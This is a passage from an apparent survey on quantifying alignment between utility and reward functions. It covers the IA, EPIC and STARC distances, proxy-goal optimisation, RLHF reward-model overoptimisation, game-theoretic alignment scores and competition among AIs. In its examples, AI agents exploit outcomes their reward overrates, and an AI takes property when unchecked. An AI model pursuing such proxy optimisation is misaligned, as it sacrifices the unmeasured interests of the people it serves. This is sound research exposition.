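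We could instead compare Ann and Ben only on a basket of familiar outcomes, or only on outcomes that they can influence. If we hold the number of stars fixed, Ann's utility function is Ben's plus a constant, so they agree perfectly. This is the right answer as long as Ann has no power over the stars. If she could put one out, she might give up a lot of ice cream to do it, and we would not have foreseen this by comparing them only on familiar outcomes.

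### The individual-alignment measure

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, define a measure of how well an agent's preferences match those of its principal, the person it acts for. (They also study groups of principals and agents, which raise further questions about cooperation.) They normalise each utility function u by subtracting a number c(u) and dividing by the size of what remains:

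normalised u = (u − c(u)) / m(u − c(u))

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes gets 0 everywhere. The individual alignment of agent and principal is then

IA = 1 − ½ × m(principal's normalised u − agent's normalised u)

The shift c removes the arbitrary zero of the scale. It could be the mean utility, for example, and must change along with the utilities if we rescale them. The norm m measures the size of a list of numbers, as Euclidean length does, and can weight some outcomes more heavily than others. Dividing each shifted utility function by its norm removes the arbitrary unit, and the norm of the difference between the two results is the distance. With the mean as the shift, IA is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

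Sourbut and colleagues require the norm to be strictly convex, which ensures that only exactly opposite preferences score 0. The largest single difference doesn't meet this requirement. For example, suppose that the principal's normalised utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and −1, and the agent's are −1, 0.5 and 1. The largest difference is 2, so IA would be 0, although the preferences are not exactly opposite. With the mean as the shift and a Euclidean norm, IA depends only on the correlation ρ between the two functions:

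IA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

Sourbut and colleagues give some weight to every outcome of the game, not only to the equilibria, where no player could do better by changing their own strategy alone. One could argue for weighting only the equilibria, on the grounds that disagreement about an outcome doesn't matter if self-interested players would never end up there. Sourbut and colleagues reply that which outcomes are equilibria depends partly on how capable the players are, and they want to measure alignment separately from capability. The players' preferences disagree just as much whatever outcome they reach.

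Ann's interest in the stars would not affect this measure. In a game, an outcome is a combination of the players' strategies. No strategy affects the stars, so the preference adds the same constant to Ann's expected utility for every outcome, and the shift removes that constant. The measure still counts outcomes that the players could produce but never would.

### A high score with a bad favourite

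Suppose there are 100 equally weighted outcomes. H, the human, gives 50 of them a utility of 1 and the other 50 a utility of 0. A, the AI, gives the same utilities, except that it gives 2 to one outcome that H rates 0. The means are 0.5 and 0.52 for H and A respectively, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.519, and the average product of the two utilities is 0.5. The correlation is therefore (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.52) / (0.5 × 0.519), or about 0.92, and IA is about 0.81.

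If A can choose freely, it picks the one outcome A and H disagree about, which is among H's worst. If we instead draw two outcomes at random and let A choose between them, H loses only when the pair consists of that outcome and one of the 50 that H likes, which happens in 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about 1 per cent.

Adding more outcomes makes the score even less informative. Suppose there are 10,000 outcomes, half of them are good for H, and A overrates one in the same way. The correlation is then above 0.999 and IA is 0.98, but A's favourite outcome is still one of H's worst. If the norm is instead the largest difference, and the shift is the midpoint of the range, IA is 0 in both cases. This detects the problem, but an AI that wants the opposite of everything H wants also scores 0.

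### Reward functions that look different

Reward functions need more normalisation than utility functions, because rescaling is not the only change that leaves an agent's preferences over policies intact. The patient fisher and the warden had quite different rewards, yet they ranked every policy in the same order. The explanation is potential shaping. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

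γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the lake example γ is 1/2. We can triple the warden's rewards and then shape them with a potential of −4 for a full lake and −2 for a thin one.

| Action | Three times the warden's reward | Shaping | Fisher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a full lake | 3 | ½ × (−4) + 4 = 2 | 5 |
| Strip a full lake | 3 | ½ × (−2) + 4 = 3 | 6 |
| Spare a thin lake | 0 | ½ × (−4) + 2 = 0 | 0 |
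| Strip a thin lake | 0 | ½ × (−2) + 2 = 1 | 1 |

Over time, almost all of the shaping cancels out. Each season adds half the potential of the next state, and the following season, whose rewards count half as much, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ of the first state remains, so every policy that starts with a full lake gains exactly 4. This is why each of the fisher's values was 3 times the warden's plus 4.

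Euclidean distance does not capture this. Over the four rows of the table, the distance between the fisher's rewards and the warden's original ones is about 6.5. A second fisher, with better nets, lands 8 tonnes instead of 6 by stripping a full lake. The distance between the two fishers' rewards is only 2, but their best policies differ. The second does best by stripping the lake whenever it is full and sparing it whenever it is thin, which is worth 10.67, compared with 10 for always sparing it. If the first fisher followed the second's best policy, the first would lose 2 of the 3 tonnes that separate the best policy from the worst.

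### EPIC

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores shaping and scale. They meant it to replace the usual test of a learned reward function, which is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. They point out that an agent can pass this test with the wrong preferences. Suppose the user likes state A best, then B, then C, but the agent has learned to rank C above B. The agent will behave perfectly until A is out of reach, and then go to C, the user's least favourite state.

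To calculate EPIC, we first replace each reward function R with a canonical version:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward from s′) − (average reward from s) − γ × (overall average reward)

Here we average over actions and next states drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s, but also lowers the average that the formula subtracts, so the change cancels out. Changes to the potential of s′ also cancel out. We then calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical functions over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which equals 1 − IA in the Euclidean case.

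Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If an agent follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best one for R_A, its regret under R_A is at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ is the size of the rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the agents do. If one of the two best policies makes some transition ten times as often as the coverage distribution does, K must be at least 10. The guarantee can be very loose. With uniform coverage, K could be as high as 8 in the lake example, and the number multiplying ‖R_A‖ and the distance would be 256.

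EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment works. If all states and actions have equal weight, the EPIC distance between the fisher and the warden is about 0.19, slightly more than the 0.17 between the two fishers, even though the fisher and the warden rank all policies identically. They agree only because stripping the lake makes it thin. If somebody restocked it every spring, the fisher would always strip it and the warden wouldn't care. EPIC counts this potential disagreement because it includes transitions that are impossible at this lake but might be possible at another.

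According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), including impossible transitions also means that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on transitions unlike any in their training data, where the functions' values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a variant, DARD, which uses information about how the environment behaves.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) defines the distance for one particular environment and obtains stronger guarantees. It ignores differences due to shaping and to a second harmless change, called S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward of each action the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 for one and 0 for the other have the same expected value as rewards of 5 for both. Rewards for impossible transitions don't matter.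 Two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if we can turn one into the other by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

To compute a STARC distance between two utility functions, we replace each with a representative of all the functions that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, divide each representative by its size, and measure the distance between the results. One way to choose a representative is to fix any policy and calculate how much the agent gains or loses by taking each action once and then following that policy. If the fixed policy is "always spare", the first fisher loses 1.5 by stripping once, whether the lake is full or thin, and the warden loses 0.5 in both states. These losses are identical after we divide by size, so the distance between the first fisher and the warden is 0. The second fisher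 gains 0.5 by stripping a full lake and loses 1.5 by stripping a thin one. If we use Euclidean distance and halve it so that the maximum is 1, the two fishers are 0.53 apart.

| Compared with the first fisher | Euclidean distance | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | 6.5 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Fisher with better nets | 2 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance limits regret from both sides. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under reward function R₁. Suppose an agent with reward function R₂ switches from π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. Then

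J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × STARC distance

where U is a constant for the environment. The bracket is the difference in value between the best and worst policies under R₁, so the bound limits the share of the achievable value that can be lost. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards instead, which may be huge even when the choice of policy hardly matters. The STARC bound also applies to every change of policy that R₂ favours, not just to a switch to its best policy.

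In the other direction, some switch between policies that R₂ favours or is indifferent to always lowers J₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × STARC distance, for another positive constant L. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds equals the STARC distance multiplied by a factor that stays between two fixed limits. The STARC paper describes this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between reward functions, which seems fair for one known environment with finitely many states.

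However, the constant U may be large. The choice between 100 outcomes is an environment with one state and 100 actions, in which the STARC distance (again halved) between H and A is 0.19. A's choice gives H the least possible utility, so U must be at least 5. With 10,000 outcomes, the distance is 0.02 and U must be at least 50, so no single distance is safe in every environment.

Skalse and colleagues also compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance calculated with the same norms. In large environments the distance has to be estimated from samples, which is harder. In a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward function and a shaped version of itself, although the true distance is 0.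 They estimated a distance of about 1.7 between the function and its exact opposite, so the estimates were inaccurate but in the right order.

All these measures require both reward functions, but as Gleave and colleagues note, the true one is rarely available outside benchmarks. Observing behaviour doesn't fully solve this, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

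### Utility functions that leave something out

People who specify a goal for an AI system may forget something they care about or have no way to measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a robot optimises such an incomplete goal. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes that compete for limited resources, and the human's utility rises with each attribute. The robot's proxy utility function rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its proxy utility until that utility is close to its maximum.

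One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers' utility is the sum of these four values. None can fall below 0, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 16. A robot rewarded only for revenue and engagement may begin by using spare resources to raise both to 5, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being until both reach 0. Revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1, less than at the start.

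In general, if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the human's utility can then fall below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result also requires a condition on the human's preferences and the available resources. Roughly, states of the world that are far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or very bad. The condition holds, for instance, if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. More revenue then brings less and less benefit, while the sacrifices made to get it do not become less harmful.

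This result applies to real systems only as far as its assumptions hold. The model assumes that the robot can always lower one attribute without making the others harder to maintain. That would not be true of a website that can't earn revenue once its community has collapsed. Many attributes also would not be catastrophic even at their lowest possible level. Still, the theorem explains why the same goal can work well at first and badly later.

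Their remedies limit what the robot does, or for how long, instead of completing the utility function. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, and its proxy is the human's utility with those attributes held fixed, any improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. This may be hard to arrange, because the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the human can regularly update the proxy so that it always covers the attributes where resources currently do the most good. This works for small steps if the robot never wastes resources and the human can still correct it. Without assumptions like these, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

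### Low error and low regret

Developers most commonly optimise a learned reward function when training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to score well on it. Developers often test the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why a good result isn't enough. Training pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted rewards, including some that the reward model overrates. An error that is small on average can therefore lead to large regret.

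The problem gets worse as the language model's behaviour moves away from the data used to train the reward model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that combines the reward model's squared error on its training data with a coefficient for how far the new behaviour has moved from that data. In the example with 100 outcomes, if A's utilities are a learned estimate of H's, the average squared error is 4/100, and its square root is 0.2. A policy that always picks the overrated outcome gives it 100 times its weight in the data, so the error in the policy's value is √100 × 0.2 = 2.

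This also happens in practice. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained a language model on a proxy reward model and judged it with a stronger one. The proxy score kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then fell. The paper proposes considering a range of plausible reward functions and looking for a policy with low regret across them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests measuring the reward model's error by finding, among the policies that optimise the proxy, the one whose true value differs most from its predicted value, rather than by averaging over a fixed set of data. We would then train the reward model to make that difference small.

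Low error isn't always necessary either. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which train a system by gradually making highly rewarded outputs more likely. Outputs with mediocre rewards can become so likely that progress stalls for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives these outputs low scores can help the system reach better ones sooner. Whether an error helps or hurts depends on the system's initial behaviour and the training method, so no measure of distance between the reward functions can by itself predict the result of a particular training run.

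### How similar is similar enough

Suppose that after normalisation, the utilities of H and A differ by at most ε for every outcome. If A chooses y over x, then H's utility for y can be at most 2ε lower than for x, because A can overrate y by at most ε and underrate x by at most ε. The same bound holds for lotteries. It doesn't depend on how A searches or learns, or on how capable A becomes, as long as the comparison covers every outcome that A can bring about.

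An average difference gives much weaker protection. It is adequate if chance or another person determines the options, as with the random pairs of outcomes, where H lost about one time in a hundred. But an agent that can search all the outcomes for its favourite will find the rare ones it overrates. A high correlation therefore gives little reassurance unless the remaining error is small even compared with the weight of the rarest outcome. For a fixed environment, STARC's measure of similarity gives a limit on the share of achievable value that an agent can lose. If the environment may change, we also need to compare transitions that are impossible today, which EPIC can do.

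When A's utility function omits something that H cares about, ε is at least half of the largest difference that this thing alone can make to H's utility. If that difference is large, ε is large even if the two functions agree about everything else, and only limits on how far A can change that thing can protect H.

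## Alignment between players in a game

The measures described so far compare what two agents want, regardless of what they do. In a game, each player's result also depends on what the others do. Players may therefore help each other despite having different aims, or do badly together even when their aims are almost the same.

### Between constant sums and common payoffs

Game theorists call the players' utilities payoffs. In a common-payoff game, every outcome gives all players the same payoff. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs in every outcome add up to the same total, so with two players, one's gain is the other's loss. If the total is zero, the game is zero-sum. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) describes common-interest and zero-sum games as the two poles, with other social interactions lying between them.

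In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked how to measure the alignment between players in games that are neither common-payoff nor constant-sum. He wanted a number that is highest for common-payoff games, lowest for constant-sum games, and unchanged by a positive affine transformation of either player's payoffs. He thought it would probably have to depend on the players' strategies as well as their payoffs. It also need not be symmetric, since one player may look after the other and get nothing in return.

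The prisoner's dilemma is a natural test. A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The obvious measure of their alignment is the correlation between their payoffs. Each player's payoffs have a mean of 2.25 and a variance of about 3.69, and the average product of the two players' deviations from the mean is about −2.56, so the correlation is −2.56/3.69, or about −0.69. The IA measure from the previous section would be 0.08. Correlation is 1 in common-payoff games and −1 in constant-sum games, and rescaling the payoffs doesn't change it.

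Turner had already considered correlation and doubted that it was the answer. It is symmetric, so it can't distinguish a player who always cooperates from a partner who always defects. It also doesn't depend on what the players do. Finally, it gives every outcome the same weight, including outcomes that nobody would choose. For example, suppose A chooses the row and B the column:

| | Left | Right |
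|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | −10, 10 | 1, 1 |

A does better in the top row whatever B does. B can therefore expect A to choose that row, and will choose the right-hand column, so both get 2. Yet the correlation is −0.98, because of one outcome that A would never allow. Turner's own example had −0.5 and 0.5 in that cell, which gives a correlation of 0.93, so the objection matters only when the unlikely outcomes are extreme.

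We could instead weight each outcome by how often the players' actual strategies produce it, but this would ignore disagreements about outcomes that never occur, which Sourbut and colleagues want to count. The correlation is also undefined if neither player acts at random, because one outcome then has all the weight.

In *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, the economists Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022) subtract each player's mean payoff and then split the game into two parts. The common-interest part gives every player the average of all the players' payoffs, and the zero-sum part contains the rest. Their index is the zero-sum part's share of the sum of squared payoffs, so it is 0 for common-interest games and 1 for zero-sum games. For the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 25/29.5, or about 0.85.

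The index gives sensible values in games where players contribute to a common fund. Suppose each of four people can put money into a fund that pays every member a fixed amount per dollar contributed. If that amount is 25 cents, the fund only redistributes money, and the formula that Demuynck and colleagues derive gives an index of 1. At 50 cents the index is 0.75, and at 75 cents it is about 0.43. However, the index doesn't meet Turner's condition about rescaling. If we multiply B's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 10, the index falls from 0.85 to 0.57, although neither player's preferences have changed. This may not matter if the payoffs are sums of money, but utilities have no common unit.

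Another difficulty is that a player's incentives depend only on how their own choice affects their own payoff. In the table below, the first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Zero-sum game | Common-payoff game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only B defects | 0, 5 | −2, 2 | 2, 2 |
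| Only A defects | 5, 0 | 2, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In all three games, each player gains exactly 2 by defecting, whatever the other player does. A measure based only on incentives would therefore give all three the same score, but the second and third are at opposite ends of the scale under Turner's conditions. The games differ only in how each player's choice affects the other player. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* shows that this ambiguity is common. Every game splits into four components, one of which is strategically equivalent both to a zero-sum game and to a common-interest game.

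### Scoring what a player does

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of AI alignment, answered Turner with a formula that measures how B's choice affects A. Suppose A follows strategy α and B follows strategy β, either of which may involve chance. Write U(α, β) for A's expected utility. The alignment of B with A is then

(U(α, β) − min U(α, β′)) / (max U(α, β′) − min U(α, β′))

where the minimum and maximum are over every strategy β′ that B could have followed. The score is 0 if B does the worst thing possible for A, given A's strategy, and 1 if B does the best.

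If A cooperates in the first prisoner's dilemma, A gets 3 when B cooperates and 0 when B defects. B therefore scores (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1 for cooperating and (0 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 0 for defecting. If A defects, A gets 5 when B cooperates and 1 when B defects, so B's scores are again 1 and 0. If B cooperates with a probability of 70 per cent, B's score is 0.7 whether A cooperates or defects.

The formula is asymmetric, takes the players' strategies into account and doesn't change when we rescale A's payoffs. Turner considered his question solved. However, the formula doesn't include B's utility function, so B can have an alignment score of 1 even in a zero-sum game. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and A wins if they match while B wins if they differ. If A shows heads and B also shows heads, B loses but gets an alignment score of 1. Turner hadn't expected this but came to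 think it was right, since a selfless player could lose on purpose.

We can restore the two extremes by assuming that B does whatever is best for B, given A's strategy. B then scores 0 in constant-sum games and 1 in common-payoff games, as long as B's choice affects the payoffs. But B also scores 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players could gain from cooperating, so this version no longer distinguishes partial conflict from total conflict.

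The score is undefined when B can't affect A's expected utility. This happens in the equilibrium of matching pennies, where A shows heads or tails at random and wins half the time whatever B does. To avoid this, Kosoy lets B choose after seeing what A does. If no choice makes a difference to either player, Turner suggested a score of 1, because B can't act against A's interests. Kosoy preferred to leave the score undefined, since B could equally be called perfectly misaligned.

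One reply to Kosoy was that the formula grades a single act by its effect on A, whereas "aligned" describes agents or their incentives. For example, a thief who returns a wallet because a police officer is watching scores 1, as does an honest person who returns it unobserved. When we call an AI aligned, we mean that it would act in our interests in a wide range of situations. We could treat everything an AI ever does as one game, with its whole program as its strategy. But a high score would then only mean that its behaviour has high expected utility for us, a requirement we could have stated without the formula.

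The score depends on both B's aims and B's competence. Sourbut and colleagues measure an agent's individual capability by the same fraction, but with the agent's own utility in place of A's. A player who shares A's aims but chooses between two options by tossing a coin scores only 0.5 on both measures.

Another proposal was to measure how much B would give up for A. Suppose B values each unit of A's payoff at w units of B's own. If A cooperates, cooperating lowers B's payoff by 2 and raises A's by 3, so B cooperates if w is more than 2/3. If A defects, cooperating lowers B's payoff by 1 and raises A's by 4, so B cooperates if w is more than 1/4. This comes closer to describing B's aims, but w depends on the units we use for each player's payoffs.

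There was also disagreement about what B's payoffs mean if B doesn't try to maximise them. If B always helps A to win a zero-sum game, it's hard to see in what sense B prefers to win. Turner thought that agents can have preferences without acting rationally on them. That seems right for occasional mistakes, but an agent that reliably acts against its supposed utility function probably has a different one.

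### When aligned agents leave everyone worse off

Sourbut and colleagues study delegation games, in which several principals each send an agent to act for them. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road, and each road is worse when both cars take it.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
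| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get a total of 5. They would get 10 if the first car took the beachfront. Better alignment would help here, because if each car shared its passenger's preferences, neither would have a reason to leave that better outcome.

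If two people play the prisoner's dilemma through agents that share their preferences exactly and never make mistakes, both agents defect, and each person gets 1 instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation would give. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be as close as we like to 100 per cent of the range of payoffs. For example, if mutual cooperation gives each player 0.99 and mutual defection gives each 0.01, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0, defecting is still each agent's best choice, and the principals lose 98 per cent of the range.

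The agents may share their principals' aims, but they don't share each other's. To measure this, the paper defines collective alignment:

CA = 1 − Σ sᵢ × m(μ − agent i's normalised u)

Here m is the same norm as in IA, μ is the agents' total utility after shifting and rescaling, and sᵢ is agent i's share of the total strength of the agents' preferences. The sum is the average distance between each agent and an imaginary agent that wants to maximise the agents' total utility. For two agents whose preferences are equally strong, CA equals the IA between them. CA also sets an upper limit on how far the best achievable average falls short of the ideal in which every player gets their favourite outcome. In the first prisoner's dilemma, the ideal is 5 each, but the best achievable average is 3.

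Even very high collective alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In a common version of the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower claim, plus 2 dollars for whoever made it and minus 2 dollars for the other. The correlation between their payoffs is about 0.99, because the lower claim affects them far more than the 2-dollar adjustment does. But each traveller gains by claiming a dollar less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. In a family of such games, Sourbut and colleagues show that collective alignment can approach 1 while the principals lose almost everything they could have had.

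The agents must therefore also be able to cooperate, for example by making binding commitments. The paper's collective capability, CC, measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable total the agents close. Even agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals, fully rational and fully cooperative may not achieve the highest total for the principals. Suppose the first agent's utilities are ten times its principal's, while the second agent's equal its principal's. These agents would accept a deal that gains the first principal 1 and costs the second 5, because it raises the agents' total by 10 − 5 = 5, even though it lowers the principals' total by 4. We can be sure only that no principal could do better without another doing worse. For the agents to maximise the principals' total, the ratio of each agent's utility scale to its principal's must be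 the same.

The main theorem combines these failures into a limit on how far the principals' average utility falls below the best achievable:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w₁) + (1 − CC) × (w₂ − w₀)] + R

The first term accounts for misalignment between the n principals and their agents, where mᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences and K depends on the norm. In the brackets, w₀ is the agents' average utility in the worst equilibrium if they are fully rational, w₁ is the lowest that average can be given the mistakes they actually make, and w₂ is the highest it can be. So w₀ − w₁ is the loss from mistakes, and the rest of the bracket is the loss from failing to cooperate. The number r converts the agents' units into the principals', and R accounts for unequal scales. R can be set to zero if the scales match or if all the agents have the same preferences.

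Sourbut and colleagues prove that small mistakes can leave players with almost nothing, even in a game where perfectly rational players would all get their favourite outcome. Such a game exists however small the mistakes are, measured as the fraction of their achievable utility that the players fall short by.

They also simulated random delegation games, varying one of the four measures at a time and holding the others fixed at values that ranged from 0 to 1 across the runs. The principals' welfare generally rose with each measure. In games with about ten outcomes and the other measures at 0.9, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in small games. In larger games the theorem's limit was looser.

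In a second experiment, they estimated the measures from samples of play in 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Measuring capability means comparing what agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and agents of fixed capability may never produce those other outcomes. We also need to see them act alone and together, because an agent may do well on its own but cooperate badly. However, alignment was easy to estimate only because the samples included every player's payoffs. An observer who saw only the players' choices would first have to infer their utility functions.

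### Competition between misaligned AIs

Good results may also be possible without any similar agent. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a user who must choose an action without knowing some relevant facts. Several companies offer AIs that know more, but each company has its own preferences about what she does. The companies first commit to how their AIs will converse, and then the user talks to the AIs and chooses.

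The main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utility functions, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's for every action and every state of the world. Up to that constant, the user's utility function lies approximately in the convex hull of the companies' utility functions. No single company's utility function has to be close to the user's. For example, suppose a doctor must prescribe one of three drugs, and each drug's manufacturer offers an AI. Each manufacturer, like the doctor, wants what is best for the patient, but adds 0.3 to the utility of prescribing its own drug. The average of the three utility functions adds 0.1 to every drug, so subtracting 0.1 gives the doctor's utility function exactly.

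Collina and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the user's expected utility in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. They assume at first that such an AI could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the AIs know. If one company switched to the AI that a perfectly aligned company would offer, the user would do at least as well as with that AI alone. Her choices would be the same whichever company switched, and in equilibrium no company can gain by changing its AI alone, so the switch wouldn't raise the weighted average of the companies' utilities. That average differs from the user's utility function by at most ε, apart from the constant. The switch could therefore raise her utility by at most 2ε, so she must already be that close to what the aligned AI would give her.

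Two other versions need weaker assumptions about what the user can learn. In one, she honestly reports her current estimates and usually picks the action that looks best. If her information and the AIs' are substitutes, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other, she still does nearly as well as possible after a long enough conversation. In the other, she tries all the AIs and then uses only the best one, and the 2ε guarantee holds even if a perfectly aligned AI could not lead her to the best action.

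The companies must respond to each other for this to work. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, but their utilities add up to the judge's. If each behaves as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. Guilt and innocence are then equally likely when the judge hears "innocent", and she is assumed to acquit in a tie. Her expected utility is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone, compared with 2 if she had full information.

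It is less clear how often real AIs meet the condition. If the doctor could also prescribe rest, the three manufacturers' average would overrate every drug by 0.1 compared with rest, and competition wouldn't correct this shared bias. If developers all aim for the user's utility function and their errors are random and independent, the average of enough AIs' utility functions will be close to it. But with ten actions and ten states, the paper's formula requires 415 AIs to be 95 per cent sure that ε is at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIs trained on similar data also probably don't make independent errors.

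Collina and colleagues tested the condition by asking a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. One prompt represented the user, and 100 rewordings of it represented the AIs. The best weighted average of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single AI. For film ratings, where the target was real people's average ratings, the reduction was about 71 per cent, although the unweighted average was worse than the best single AI. On opinion polls, weighted combinations of language models' answers also matched individual people better than any one model did. But these are average errors, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The proof still works if the bound covers fewer outcomes, but a low average error doesn't guarantee a small ε.

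They also computed equilibria for small markets with up to six AIs. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second AI often improved the user's outcome a lot. But real companies may not reach an equilibrium, and real users may not draw the right conclusions from what the AIs tell them. The proof also covers only one company switching at a time, so it doesn't apply to companies that can make binding agreements. Because the user always makes the final choice, the theorem doesn't apply to AIs that act on their own.

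### Sharing aims and making deals

An employee who does a job well for a wage can serve the employer's aims without sharing them. Some people would call this employee aligned. In theoretical work on AI, "aligned" more often means that an AI wants what we want and would pursue it without being offered anything in return.

Games with very different levels of conflict can end in the same payoffs if the players can pay each other. Demuynck and colleagues compare three games with indices of 0, about 0.51 and about 0.997, ranging from pure common interest to almost pure conflict. All three have the same coco value, a prediction of what each player will get when such payments are possible. In each game, the players choose the outcome with the highest total, 240, and the first player ends up with 95 and the second with 145. In the game with the most conflict, that outcome gives the first player −180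 and the second 420, so the second pays the first 275.

But a deal depends on what each side can do to the other. Suppose an AI can take someone's property, so that the AI gains 2 units of utility and the owner loses 10. If the owner cannot retaliate, the AI takes it. If the owner becomes powerful enough to do the same to the AI, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and each may agree to leave the other alone as long as the other does too. By Kosoy's formula, the AI's score rises from 0 to 1, although it still wants the property as much as before. If the owner loses that power, the AI has no reason to keep to the agreement.

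## Revealed preference: from choices to a utility function

The games in the previous section specified every player's payoffs. Usually we see only what people choose and have to infer the payoffs. Economists do this with revealed preference, which assumes that someone who chooses one option when another was available likes the first at least as much. When Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938, most economists thought that nobody could measure utility, and he wanted to remove it from economics and study choices alone, as Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). His successors, however, proved that if a shopper's purchases are consistent in a certain sense, we can construct a utility function that fits them.

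### Two visits to a market

Suppose a shopper buys rice and beans on two visits to a market. The table gives the amount of rice, in kilograms, and then the amount of beans.

| | Prices | Basket bought | Cost of this basket | Cost of the other visit's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Second visit | 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 8 |

On the first visit, the shopper could have bought the second basket and spent the remaining 2 on extra food. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, they must strictly prefer the first basket to the second. By the same reasoning, the second visit implies that they strictly prefer the second basket to the first. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both purchases.

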